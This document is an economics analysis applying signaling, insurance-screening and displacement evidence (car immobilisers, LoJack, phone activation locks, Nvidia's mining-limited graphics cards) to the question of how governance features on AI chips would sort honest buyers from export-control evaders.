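Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, argued that an employer can learn something about applicants from their education only if education costs the more productive applicants less. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2, and *y* units of education cost the first group *y* and the second *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive group gets no education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and the more productive group gets *y*\* units if 2 − *y*\*/2 is greater than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly.

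Buying only governed chips could signal that a buyer is honest, much as a diploma signals ability. Suppose buyers who do so receive a benefit worth *r*, such as quicker delivery or fewer inspections. If governed and ungoverned chips are otherwise equally good purchases, honest buyers will choose governed chips and evaders will not, provided that *r* is larger than the burden the governance features place on honest buyers and smaller than the burden they place on evaders. Nvidia already gives its monitored partners in Southeast Asia preferred access to chips, which resembles such a benefit.

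Location checks help inspectors identify likely evaders because the checks mainly burden owners in forbidden countries. An inspector would learn much less from seeing a buyer avoid a feature that slowed every chip equally. A company's country of registration is also weak evidence, since honest buyers and evaders can both set up shell companies cheaply.

In Spence's example, raising *y*\* from 1.1 to 1.9 increases the productive workers' education cost from 0.55 to 0.95, but the employer learns nothing more. Similarly, once a feature is burdensome enough to put off evaders, any further burden designers place on honest owners is wasted.

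An employer's beliefs also influence applicants' choices, which can then confirm the beliefs. The same can happen with inspectors and chip buyers. If inspectors regard ungoverned chips as suspicious, buyers who only mildly dislike governance features will switch to governed chips, and the remaining owners of ungoverned chips will deserve more suspicion. If inspectors treat both kinds of chip alike, the mild objectors will keep choosing ungoverned chips, and a buyer's choice will reveal little. The same governance feature could therefore produce strong evidence about buyers in one country and weak evidence in another.

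### Insurance menus

*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) studies insurers that cannot tell safe customers from risky ones but can offer a choice of policies. Suppose half of all drivers have a 10% chance of an accident costing $10,000, and the other half have a 20% chance. A single policy with full cover must cost $1,500 to break even, although a safe driver costs the insurer only $1,000 on average. A rival can offer slightly less cover for slightly less money. Safe drivers switch because they are less likely to need the missing cover, and the first insurer is left with the risky drivers and loses money.

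In a lasting outcome, risky drivers buy full cover at a price that reflects their risk. Safe drivers get only partial cover, limited just enough that risky drivers don't want it. Safe drivers are worse off than if there were no risky drivers, and risky drivers gain nothing from that loss. Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that the market may have no lasting outcome, for example when risky drivers are few.

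A governed chip resembles an insurance policy with partial cover, since honest buyers lose little by choosing it and evaders would lose much more. But insurers compete for safe customers because they are cheaper to serve, while a chipmaker earns the same from honest buyers and evaders, so competition won't necessarily separate the two groups. The chipmaker also controls only some of the buyers' options, because owners of legacy chips and foreign makers set their own prices.

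### When buyers separate

Buyers sort themselves by intended use only if the governance features burden evaders more than most other buyers. Buyers also need an alternative to the governed chip, because otherwise evaders must buy it or go without. And the seller must not know the intended use. If Nvidia knew it, the company could refuse the order, and the buyer's choice of chip would add no information.

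Economists call an outcome separating if different types of buyer choose different products, and pooling if they choose the same one. In the previous section's example, evaders would pay up to 21 for a legacy chip, privacy-minded buyers up to 11 and buyers with no burden up to 1. A price between 11 and 21 therefore separates the evaders from everyone else. Between 1 and 11, privacy-minded buyers choose legacy chips too, and below 1 all three groups pool on ungoverned chips if there are enough for everyone. Buyers can also pool on governed chips, most obviously when evaders can defeat the feature at almost no cost.

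Real buyers will probably separate only partly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 buyers are evaders, and 40 of them choose ungoverned chips, as do 38 of the 950 ordinary buyers. The table compares this case with one in which 190 ordinary buyers choose ungoverned chips instead of 38.

| Case and type of chip | Evaders | Ordinary buyers | Evaders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 ordinary buyers leave: ungoverned | 40 | 38 | 51% |
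| 38 ordinary buyers leave: governed | 10 | 912 | 1.1% |
| 190 ordinary buyers leave: ungoverned | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 190 ordinary buyers leave: governed | 10 | 760 | 1.3% |

The odds that the owner of an ungoverned chip is an evader equal the odds among all buyers, 50 to 950, multiplied by how much likelier evaders are than ordinary buyers to choose such a chip. If 80% of evaders and 4% of ordinary buyers choose one, the multiplier is 20 and the odds are slightly better than even. If 20% of ordinary buyers choose one and evaders behave as before, the multiplier falls to 4 and the odds fall to about 1 to 5, because many more of the owners are ordinary buyers.

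A regulator needs to count misuse among all 1,000 buyers, including those whose chips send no reports. About 1% of the owners of governed chips would be evaders, compared with 5% of all buyers before the feature arrived. Looking only at governed chips would therefore suggest a fall of almost four-fifths, even if every evader carried on as before.

### Ungoverned chips as evidence

The same sorting can help inspectors find evaders. If inspecting an evader always exposes them, inspecting the 78 owners of ungoverned chips in the first case would catch 40 evaders, while inspecting 78 buyers at random would catch about four. In the second case, inspecting 78 of the 230 owners of ungoverned chips would catch about 14, still more than three times as many as random inspection.

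Even in the first case, nearly half the owners of ungoverned chips are innocent, so possession would be a reasonable ground for an inspection but a poor one for a penalty. Inspectors also have to know who owns the chips, which may be the hardest part when they came through the grey market.

The purchase date also matters. Owning A100s says nothing about a company's intentions if it bought them before governed chips were available, because it had no choice between the two. An inspector can learn more about the intentions of a company that bought used A100s after turning down governed chips with the same performance at a similar price. Purchase dates and prices would let inspectors rule out many owners who just haven't replaced their machines.

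A careful evader could buy both governed and ungoverned chips, running some ordinary work on a few governed ones for show and the rest of its work on the others. The governed chips would cost the evader no more than they cost an honest company, so by Spence's reasoning, buying them is worthless as a signal of honesty. To tell the two buyers apart, an observer would need to know whether each also has ungoverned chips.

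### Privacy and sovereignty

Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) point out that the models of Spence and of Rothschild and Stiglitz assume that people differ in only one hidden respect, despite evidence that several matter. Chip buyers can differ in what they plan to do and in how much they dislike outside monitoring. A law firm might refuse a reporting channel to protect its clients. A defence ministry outside the United States might refuse any chip that an American company or agency could locate, even if it would use the chip as its licence allows.

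Lin (2022), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, separated two motives for withholding data in an experiment on consumers. The instrumental motive is to avoid the money people expect to lose if a firm learns the truth about them, and the intrinsic motive is a taste for privacy in itself. Lin found that differences in the intrinsic taste outweighed the instrumental motive, and that the people who withheld data were not simply those with something to hide, as they would be if only the instrumental motive existed. The same could be true of companies, though a firm that buys thousands of chips may weigh money more heavily than a person filling in a survey.

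*The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2014), a theoretical paper, concludes that when a consumer knows she is being watched and may care what the watcher infers, her choices reveal very little about her preferences without strong assumptions about her concern for privacy. A chip buyer who expects inspectors to study the order is in a similar position. An evader may buy chips with governance features to look innocent, and an honest firm may buy chips without them because it objects to being judged.

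Inspectors can recover some of the lost information from what they already know about buyers. Suppose that 120 of the 190 ordinary buyers of ungoverned chips are public bodies with an open policy against foreign monitoring, and that only two of the 40 evaders are. Setting this group aside leaves 108 buyers, 38 of them evaders, which raises the share of evaders from 17% to 35%. This works only until evaders learn to buy through public bodies.

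Car insurance data show how dislike of monitoring protects people with something to hide. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied an American insurer that offered new customers possible discounts for plugging a tracking device into their cars. In theory, the best drivers should accept first. Those who refuse then look worse on average and face higher prices, so the next best accept, and so on until only the worst refuse. In practice, only about 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer disliked monitoring as much as losing $93, which helped to stop this process.

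If the same happens with chips, many ordinary buyers will turn down an optional feature alongside evaders. But the drivers' two motives did not cancel out. Safer drivers disliked monitoring less, so refusal still indicated higher risk. Lin describes the opposite possibility, in which safer drivers object more strongly to sharing their location and refusal no longer marks a bad driver. Chip buyers could follow either pattern, but a strong preference for sovereignty among law-abiding governments would make Lin's more likely.

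### Selection and deterrence

Misuse can differ between governed and ungoverned chips for two reasons. One is selection, in which different buyers choose each kind of chip. The other is deterrence, in which the same buyer behaves better with a governed chip than with an ungoverned one. Only deterrence directly reduces total misuse, though selection can help indirectly by guiding inspections.

In the case with 78 ungoverned buyers, suppose that six of the ten evaders who bought governed chips give up their plans for fear of exposure. The 40 evaders with ungoverned chips carry on, so the total number of evaders falls from 50 to 44, or by 12%. Someone who looked only at the 922 governed buyers would find four evaders, or 0.4%, and comparing that with the original 5% could wrongly conclude that misuse had fallen by more than 90%.

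Jin and Vasserman could separate changes in driving behaviour from selection because the insurer removed the tracking device after at most six months. With data on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, they compared each monitored driver's claims during and after monitoring, and adjusted for other trends using unmonitored drivers' claims over the same period. Drivers who accepted the device were about 30% safer while it was in the car. This change in behaviour accounted for 64% of the initial gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers, and Jin and Vasserman attribute the rest to selection.

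The split could be very different for AI chips. A driver can easily brake more gently, but a company that rents forbidden computing to Chinese customers would have to give up that business. Selection would probably explain more of the gap, especially while ungoverned chips remain easy to buy. Jin and Vasserman also caution that drivers who refused the device may be less able to change their behaviour. The same caution would apply to buyers who refused a voluntary governance feature.

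### Testing for hidden information

Insurance researchers have a standard test for whether customers know something that insurers don't. Chiappori and Salanié (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, set out to provide a simple and general version, and Chiappori and Salanié (2002), in *Testing Contract Theory*, explain how it works. One equation predicts whether a driver buys full cover, and another predicts whether the driver has an accident:

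*y* = 1 if *Xβ* + *ε* > 0, and *z* = 1 if *Xγ* + *η* > 0.

Here *y* is whether the driver bought full cover, *z* is whether the driver had an accident, and *X* is everything the insurer knows about the driver. The coefficients *β* and *γ* measure how much those facts matter, while *ε* and *η* represent everything else. If *ε* and *η* are positively correlated, drivers who buy more cover than *X* predicts also tend to have more accidents than it predicts.

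For chips, *y* would be 1 if the company chose an ungoverned chip when it could have bought a governed one, and *z* would be 1 if an audit later found a forbidden use or location. *X* would include the company's country, owners, industry, size and past orders, and the prices it faced. A positive correlation would mean that the choice of chip revealed something the seller or regulator did not already know. Leaving something they did know out of *X*, such as an earlier violation, could produce a correlation unrelated to hidden information. Chiappori and Salanié give the same warning about omitting drivers' accident records.

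Governance features also affect how often misuse is detected. In the case with 230 ungoverned buyers, suppose that the feature exposes nine of the ten governed evaders but ordinary investigations catch only two of the 40 ungoverned ones. Recorded misuse would then be 1.2% among governed buyers and 0.9% among the others, so the ungoverned group would appear to misuse chips less. Insurance researchers have a milder version of this problem because drivers don't report every accident, and their coverage affects which ones they report. Most studies therefore concentrate on accidents that involve injuries or more than one vehicle, which are harder to hide. A chip study would need to audit random samples of both groups in the same way.

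The correlation test has a mixed record. In their 2000 study of car insurance, Chiappori and Salanié could not reject a correlation of zero, and most later studies in their survey had the same result. But Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues found a positive correlation in French data in *Asymmetric information in insurance*. The survey also reports that people who buy annuities, which pay an income for life, live longer than others of the same age and sex.

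A zero correlation doesn't prove that buyers are hiding nothing. *Advantageous Selection, Moral Hazard, and Insurer Sorting on Risk* describes an American car-insurance market in which safer drivers bought more cover but took less care once they had it, so the two effects cancelled out. *Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection and Learning in Automobile Insurance* (2010) notes that cautious people can produce the same masking. Cautious companies that never break the rules might buy ungoverned chips because they fear a remote shutdown, which would hide the evaders' effect on the correlation.

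A positive result can't separate selection from deterrence either, because both would make misuse more common on ungoverned chips. Random assignment can separate them. Chiappori and Salanié describe an American health insurance experiment of the 1970s in which researchers randomly assigned families to 14 plans, so differences in their use of care could not come from their choice of plan. A chipmaker could do something similar by sending a firmware update to existing customers in random order and auditing them all the same way. Any early difference in misuse between customers with and without the update would reflect deterrence, if they had not yet had time to change chips.

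Testing for selection requires a different experiment. Chiappori and Salanié describe a credit card company that randomly divided 600,000 names among offers with different interest rates and terms. People who accepted the worse offers defaulted more often, even after controlling for everything the company could observe about them. A chipmaker could similarly randomize the discounts it offers customers on governed chips. If customers who refused even a large discount failed audits more often than their records predicted, refusal would be useful evidence beyond what those records show.

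Probably no one has yet run such a test on AI chips, because the data hardly exist. Nvidia could compare customers who enrolled voluntarily in Fleet Intelligence with those who did not, but enrolment records alone don't measure misuse. Smuggling prosecutions document misuse, but only in the cases investigators happened to find.

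## Displacement when only new cars and phones carry the control

Records of car theft are better than records of chip smuggling because owners report stolen cars. When carmakers fit a security device only to new cars, researchers can count thefts of cars with and without it and use the counts to calculate the displacement rate, *D*. This is the rise in unwanted activity on unprotected units divided by the fall in that activity on protected ones.

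Suppose thieves take 1,000 newer cars and 1,000 older cars a year. Makers then fit the newer cars with an anti-theft device, and thefts of newer cars fall by 600 while thefts of older cars rise by 150. The displacement rate, *D*, is 150/600, or 25%, and the net fall is 600 × (1 − *D*), or 450. Total thefts drop from 2,000 to 1,550, a fall of 22.5%, although thefts of newer cars fall by 60%. If *D* were 100%, the device would only move thefts from newer cars to older ones. A negative *D* means that thefts of older cars fell too.

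### The European engine immobiliser

An electronic immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits when the key is not in the ignition, so a thief can't start the engine by joining wires. In November 1995 the European Union adopted a rule requiring the device in all new passenger cars from October 1998. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998, but few owners of older cars added one.

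The economists van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used Dutch records of every car theft from 1995 to 2008. They studied 24 models, such as the Volkswagen Golf and Opel Corsa, and calculated a separate theft rate for each model, year of manufacture and calendar year, which gave them 3,597 rates. A simple comparison of new cars with old ones would have been misleading, because the risk of theft varies with a car's age. But manufacturers made the immobiliser standard in different models in different years between 1995 and 1998, so the study could separate its effect from those of age and date. The equation was, in simplified form,

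ln *y* = *βI* + *δU* + effects of model, age, calendar year and year of manufacture.

Here *y* is the theft rate and *I* is the share of cars with the device as standard. *U* is 1 for cars without the device once cars with it are on the market, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *β* measures the change in the theft rate for cars with the device, and *δ* measures displacement to older cars.

Without *δ* in the equation, *β* was −0.72, which van Ours and Vollaard reported as a 72% fall in the risk of theft. With *δ* included, *β* was −0.46 and *δ* was 0.26, which they reported as a net fall of 46%, or about half, and a 26% rise for older cars.

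These coefficients are changes in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes only when they are small. The first coefficient, −0.72, means a fall of about 51%, since *e* to the power −0.72 is about 0.49. That matches the raw averages of 1.87 thefts per 1,000 fitted cars and 3.89 per 1,000 others. By the same conversion, the net fall is about 37% and the rise for older cars about 30%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), puts the net fall at 40%, which is a safer figure than "about half". The estimate for older cars has a standard error of 0.13, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no displacement to a rise of about 70%.

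The larger estimate, without *δ*, compares fitted cars with older cars that had already absorbed some displaced thefts, so it counts displacement as part of the device's benefit. The smaller estimate compares fitted cars with cars from before the changeover, so it approximates the fall in thefts to expect once every car has the device. Comparing misuse on governed and ungoverned chips after a new rule could likewise count displacement as part of the rule's benefit.

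During the changeover, the net effect depends on the share of cars that have the device. Suppose half have it, and both halves started with the same theft rate. If theft falls by 37% in the half with the device and rises by 30% in the other, the displacement rate is about 80%, and total theft falls by less than 4%. If 80% of cars have the device, the same changes give a displacement rate of about 20%, and total theft falls by almost 24%. In practice the rise for older cars would not stay at 30% throughout, but this is why a control on new units can achieve little at first.

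Farrell (2025) argues in *The great American car crime decline* that displacement fades as unprotected cars leave the road. The Dutch study measured displacement when many cars still lacked immobilisers, but 20 years after the device first appeared, almost 90% of Dutch cars had one. Farrell also suggests that immobilisers could account for the whole 85% fall in Dutch car theft by 2008, noting that some of the riskiest cars had the device before the study began. That is possible, but central locking and alarms were also spreading, and the Dutch comparison can't show that immobilisers caused the entire decline. In Australia, thefts of older cars fell along with thefts of new ones. Farrell attributes this to a national programme that fitted immobilisers to older cars, which left thieves with fewer easy targets.

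The device's estimated effect was about twice as large in the two cheapest segments of the car market as in the others, and for executive cars it was too small to distinguish from zero. Police investigators said that joyriders and people looking for a ride home gave up, while professionals who stole cars to sell were harder to deter. Van Ours and Vollaard call this evidence anecdotal, but it fits the pattern in the data.

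### Visible and hidden controls

A thief can't see an immobiliser from the street but can often guess whether a car has one by estimating the car's age from its shape or Dutch number plate. The Peugeot 205, for example, never had an immobiliser as standard and was replaced by the 206 in 1998. The last cars built without immobilisers had lower theft rates than slightly older ones, possibly because thieves mistook them for protected cars.

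American thieves could not tell which cars had LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that stays silent until the owner reports a theft and then leads the police to the car. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack was available, while other crime hardly changed. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area after LoJack was introduced. These are raw declines, and LoJack may not have caused all of them.

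The economist Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, set out why a hidden device protects cars that don't have it. A thief will steal a car if

*B*(1 − *P*) − *JP* is at least *C*.

*B* is what a buyer pays for the stolen car, *P* is the chance of getting caught, *J* is the loss from going to jail and *C* is the cost of the theft in time and equipment. Suppose *B* is $2,000, *J* is $20,000, and *P* is 5% for an ordinary car and 50% for one with LoJack. Before subtracting *C*, a thief can expect to gain $900 from an ordinary car and lose $9,000 on one with LoJack. If thieves can tell the cars apart, they take the ordinary ones. If 2% of cars have LoJack and thieves can't tell which, the average chance of capture rises to 5.9% and the expected gain from any car is about $700. Thieves whose costs are between $700 and $900 then stop stealing altogether.

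When the control is hidden, the displacement rate can be far below zero. If 2% of cars have LoJack and thefts of all cars fall by a tenth, from 1,000 to 900, thefts of fitted cars fall by two and thefts of the others fall by 98, so *D* is −49. A garage that dismantles stolen cars is at even greater risk, because a single transmitter can lead the police to it. At the same 2%, a garage that handles 50 stolen cars has a 64% chance of receiving at least one with LoJack.

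Mexico provides the opposite case with the same technology. From 2001, Ford fitted LoJack to selected new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, measured the effect using insurers' theft records from 1999 to 2004. Thefts of protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. Thefts of the same models in states without the programme rose by 52%, or about 22 a year, which gives a displacement rate of 18%. The increase was greatest in the nearest states. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes this pattern to the trade in stolen parts, since a garage repairing a particular Ford can't use parts from another make.

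The 18% covers only those Ford models. For other models, the study estimated 298 fewer thefts a year in LoJack states and 42 more elsewhere, but neither estimate was precise enough to show a real change. Adding only the 42 extra thefts would raise the displacement rate to 54%. Gonzalez-Navarro's 2008 draft, which used a somewhat different set of cars and years, found almost complete displacement. The Mexican evidence is therefore stronger on the direction of the spillover than on its size.

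AI chips are more like the Mexican Fords than American cars with LoJack, because buyers who want to avoid the control will usually know which chips to choose. Legal mandates are public, Nvidia says which chip generations its monitoring software supports, and buyers can read the contract before ordering.

A regulator could imitate LoJack by hiding trackers in a random sample of chips. This would work especially well against people who buy diverted chips in bulk. If 1% of chips contained a tracker, someone who bought ten diverted chips would have about a 10% chance of getting a tracked one, while someone who bought 1,000 would be almost certain to. But secret trackers would also confirm honest buyers' fears of back doors, so governed chips might lose customers even if the trackers deterred diversion.

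### Activation locks on phones

Apple introduced Activation Lock in autumn 2013, which lets an owner disable a stolen iPhone remotely and makes it much less valuable to a thief. Samsung added a similar feature in April 2014. Claims Journal (2014) reported police figures from three cities. The New York figures cover the first five months of 2014 and the same months of 2013, while the San Francisco and London figures cover the six months before and after Apple's change.

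The table gives the reported changes in theft or robbery and the displacement rates they would imply under two assumptions about how many Samsung phones thieves took beforehand.

| City | Apple | Samsung | *D* if Samsung thefts equalled Apple thefts | *D* if Samsung thefts were one-fifth of Apple thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | −19% | More than +40% | Over 210% | Over 42% |
| San Francisco | −38% | +12% | 32% | 6% |
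| London | −24% | +3% | 13% | 3% |

New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, concluded that criminals had learned to target phones without the lock, according to WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014). But Elmer-DeWitt (2014) objected that the charts gave percentage changes without the underlying numbers. As the table shows, the New York figures could mean that fewer than half of the prevented thefts moved to Samsung phones, or that total thefts rose. Samsung thefts could also have increased because more people were carrying Samsung phones.

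Other crime was falling at the same time. CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* reports that from 2013 to 2014 all robberies and thefts in San Francisco fell by 22%, those involving smartphones by 27% and those involving iPhones by 40%. If iPhone thefts would otherwise have followed the general trend, the lock could explain a fall of only about 23%. *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London* shows that the officials who released these later figures had also campaigned for the locks. That is a reason to be careful with their explanation, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. The phone evidence is consistent with some displacement by brand but can't establish a rate.

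### Older tractors

Thieves avoid security devices, but lawful buyers may also avoid a control that makes a product harder to own. Many newer tractors need software controlled by the maker and its dealers to diagnose certain faults or accept certain replacement parts. In January 2020, Minnesota's Star Tribune reported strong demand at Midwestern farm auctions for tractors from the late 1970s and 1980s, including a 1979 John Deere that sold for $61,000.

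The auction price comes from the sale of a single tractor that had run for only 826 hours. The evidence that buyers wanted to avoid complicated software is anecdotal and comes from interviews with people in the trade. Farmers also had other reasons to choose old tractors, which cost much less than new ones of similar power and are mechanically simpler. To isolate the effect of software locks, a researcher would need prices for similar models made just before and just after the locks were introduced, adjusted for hours of use. To find a displacement rate, the researcher would also need to know how many buyers of old tractors would otherwise have bought new ones.

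Buyers can easily refuse a new control when the old product still does the job, as with tractors. A 40-year-old tractor can still pull a plough, but even a four-year-old AI chip is far slower than a new one. A buyer avoiding software locks would therefore give up much more by choosing an old chip than an old tractor.

### How far the evidence applies to AI chips

Dutch thieves took about one car in 200 in 1995. Even if only a tenth of the fleet had lacked immobilisers, there would have been 20 times as many unprotected cars as thieves took in a year. Displacement was limited mainly by how hard it was to find a suitable car and how long thieves were willing to look. A company that wants 10,000 ungoverned chips faces a different limit, because it could buy much of the stock for sale and drive up the price of its later purchases.

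The supply of older cars and phones without the control is fixed. As their price rises, people who want to evade the control replace privacy-minded buyers among the owners. Misuse can therefore increase even if sales don't change, so a regulator would have to measure misuse directly.

The displacement rate also depends on whether it is measured in chips or in computing power. One stolen car replaces another fairly closely, but an older chip does less work than a new one. If evaders give up 10,000 governed chips and buy 8,000 ungoverned ones that run at half the speed, the displacement rate is 80% in chips and 40% in computing power. The computing-power figure is more useful when the concern is how large a model someone can train.

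Two differences make displacement more likely for chips than for cars. Many car thieves were opportunists who gave up when the easy method stopped working, whereas a company that arranges to buy thousands of chips for a forbidden use has already committed money and staff to it. Such a company is probably more like the professionals who kept stealing executive cars. The European rule also covered every new car sold in the EU, whoever made it, so the number of unprotected cars could only fall. Foreign makers can keep adding to the supply of ungoverned AI chips, so displacement to those chips may not fade.

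The immobiliser's durability is also a poor guide to how long a governance feature will last. Car thieves took about ten years to learn to disable it electronically, but they usually had only minutes with each car, and the car's owner wanted the device to work. A chip's owner may be the person the feature is meant to restrain, and can keep the chip in a private laboratory for months while engineers look for a way to disable the feature.

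## Nvidia's mining-limited graphics cards, 2021 to 2022

In 2021 Nvidia began to slow cryptocurrency mining on new gaming cards, while older cards of the same models kept their full mining speed. Owners of the new cards had a reason to defeat the restriction and plenty of time to do it. Both versions sold openly on eBay, so the difference between their prices is the closest thing we have to a measurement of how much more buyers will pay for a chip without such a restriction.

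### Why miners wanted gaming cards

Until September 2022, people earned new coins in the cryptocurrency Ethereum by guessing numbers. Each miner's computer put its guesses through a fixed calculation called a hash, and the first computer to get a result below a target won the coins. A graphics card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second, usually given in millions (MH/s). A miner with 1% of the network's hash rate could expect about 1% of the coins, so at any moment one MH/s of Ethereum mining earned the same amount on every card, and websites published that amount. As more cards joined, the network made the target harder to reach and each card earned less.

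In February 2021 the RTX 3090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, could earn about $15 a day mining at 121 MH/s, according to Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*. At that rate, about 12 cents per MH/s, an RTX 3060 Ti running at 60 MH/s would have earned back its $400 list price in 54 days, before electricity costs. Miners bought cards in bulk, and by late March the RTX 3060 Ti averaged $1,298 on eBay, according to Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), an archive of price updates that goes back to early 2021.

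### The limiter from launch to removal

Nvidia announced the limiter on 18 February 2021, a week before its new RTX 3060 went on sale. The card's driver, the software that connects it to the rest of the computer, would detect Ethereum mining and halve the hash rate. Nvidia did not limit existing models, probably because their owners could keep using the old drivers. On the same day it announced a separate line of mining cards, called CMP, with no video outputs.

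The first version of the limiter worked badly, partly because Nvidia disabled some of it by mistake. In mid-May the company began shipping revised RTX 3060s, and on 18 May it extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that the new cards' firmware would not work with older drivers that lacked the limiter. Ethereum mining was also easy to recognise because it reads memory almost entirely at random. The limiter did not affect games or other computing, including the AI work that some buyers in China do on gaming cards.

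Boxes and shop listings for the newly limited versions carried the label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, so buyers could tell them from the originals. The RTX 3080 Ti and 3070 Ti, which came out in June, had the limiter from the start. The RTX 3090 never had it. In early tests reported in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti, 3060 LHR Tested in Cryptomining Workloads* (2021), the revised RTX 3060 mined at about 21 MH/s and the RTX 3080 Ti at about 58 MH/s, and the RTX 3060 showed no loss of speed in games.

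In August 2021, mining software raised the limited cards from about 50% to about 70% of their full hash rate. In 2022, software bypassed the limiter completely. Ethereum ended mining that September by switching to proof of stake, which chooses who updates its records based on how many coins they have pledged. Nvidia eventually removed the limiter in driver version 522.25, according to WhatToMine's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Ti LHR*.

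### What the two versions sold for

TechSpot's monthly checks of completed eBay sales give the clearest price comparison of the two versions. In August 2021 most limited RTX 3060 Tis sold for around $850, while unlimited ones cost at least $1,250. In November, Tom's Hardware put the premium for unlimited cards at 10% to 20%. Its published averages combined the two versions because, as it had explained in October, many sellers didn't say which one they had.

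Forum posts give other, anecdotal figures. In *LHR and Scalper Pricing*, a September 2021 thread started by Channel_4 (2021), another member said that old used RTX 3080s could sell for $600 more than new limited ones. The user legcramp, in a post apparently from early 2022, reported a gap of $100 on the RTX 3060 Ti and none on the RTX 3080. The November gaps in the table are the 10% to 20% premium applied to each model's average price.

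| Month | Card | Limited | Unlimited | Gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | RTX 3060 Ti | About $850 | $1,250 or more | About $400 or more | eBay sales |
| August 2021 | RTX 3080 | $1,400–1,500 | $1,800 or more | $300 or more | eBay sales |
| September 2021 | RTX 3080 | Not given | Not given | $600 | Forum post |
| November 2021 | RTX 3060 Ti | Not given | Not given | About $100–200 | Estimate from eBay sales |
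| November 2021 | RTX 3080 | Not given | Not given | About $170–340 | Estimate from eBay sales |
| Early 2022 | RTX 3060 Ti | $800 | $900 | $100 | Forum post |
| Early 2022 | RTX 3080 | Not given | Not given | None | Forum post |

The August prices suggest that miners were still bidding for limited cards. At 70% of full speed, a limited RTX 3060 Ti ran at about 42 MH/s, so at $850 it cost about $20 per MH/s. The unlimited version ran at 60 MH/s and cost $1,250, or about $21 per MH/s. If only gamers had wanted the limited card, the two prices per MH/s would have been this close only by coincidence.

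### What a miner should have paid

The two versions performed the same in games, so a miner could expect to resell either one to a gamer for the same price once mining ended. The gap should therefore equal the mining revenue that the limited card gives up:

gap = *h* × *r* × *T*.

Here *h* is the lost hash rate in MH/s, *r* is the daily revenue per MH/s and *T* is the number of days the miner expects to keep mining. If the card loses 30 MH/s, each MH/s earns $0.08 a day and mining continues for 180 days, the gap should be 30 × 0.08 × 180, or $432. This gap is *L*, the value of lost functions, in the burden described earlier.

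The $0.08 is close to actual daily earnings per MH/s in August 2021. Klotz (2021), in *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner*, put earnings at about $3.25 a day for 41 MH/s, or $0.079 per MH/s. Tom's Hardware reported that the daily profit on an RTX 3090, which mines at 121 MH/s, was less than $6 by the end of December and less than $4 in early February 2022. Those profits work out to less than $0.050 and less than $0.033 per MH/s.

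The next table shows the predicted gap for an RTX 3060 Ti over 180 days, based on these figures, if the limited card runs at 50% or 70% of full speed.

| Date | Daily revenue per MH/s | Predicted gap at 50% speed | Predicted gap at 70% speed | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | $0.079 | $428 | $257 | About $400 or more |
| November–December 2021 | Under $0.050 | Under $268 | Under $161 | About $100–200 |
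| Early 2022 | Under $0.033 | Under $179 | Under $107 | $100 (one forum post) |

The predicted and observed gaps shrink together, and the later observations fit the 70% column fairly well. The fit is less close than it appears because the November gap is paired with mining revenue from late December, when mining paid less. The later figures are also for profit, while the August figure appears to be for revenue before electricity costs.

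In August, buyers paid far more for unlimited cards than the 70% column predicts. Ethereum planned to end mining in December, about 120 days later. At 70% speed, that would have justified a price gap of about $171, and a gap of $400 makes sense only if mining lasts about 280 more days. Some miners may have expected Ethereum to miss its deadline, which it did by about nine months. Others may have doubted that the new software would keep working, in which case the 50% column fits better.

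The formula is less accurate when it compares models. A full-speed RTX 3080 ran at 98 MH/s, so the limiter reduced its hash rate by about 1.6 times as much as it reduced an RTX 3060 Ti's. The price gap between unlimited and limited RTX 3080s should therefore have been at least $650 in August, but TechSpot's figures put it at $300 or more. The true gap could have been larger, because TechSpot gave only a lower bound for the unlimited card's price. The forum member's $600 is closer to the prediction, but that isn't a reason to trust it.

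The formula leaves out the other coins that limited cards could mine. A miner's loss from the limit is the most an unlimited card could earn minus the most a limited one could earn, on any coin. An unlimited RTX 3060 Ti earned about $4.76 a day in August. If another coin had paid 80% of that on a limited card, the loss would have been $0.95 a day, or $171 over 180 days. One member of the forum thread that reported the $600 gap thought that other coins paid 90% or more, which would cut the 180-day loss to about $86. Most miners probably disagreed, since the gap on eBay was much larger. TechSpot noted that these smaller coins became harder to mine as more people switched to them.

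### A longer series from two similar cards

Prices for both versions of the same model are available for only a few months, but two similar cards provide a longer series. The RTX 3090, which had no mining limit, was barely faster in games than the mining-limited RTX 3080 Ti but mined Ethereum nearly twice as fast. In July 2021, Tom's Hardware suggested that mining explained the $600 difference in their eBay prices. The figures in this table are from TechSpot up to January 2022 and from Tom's Hardware after that.

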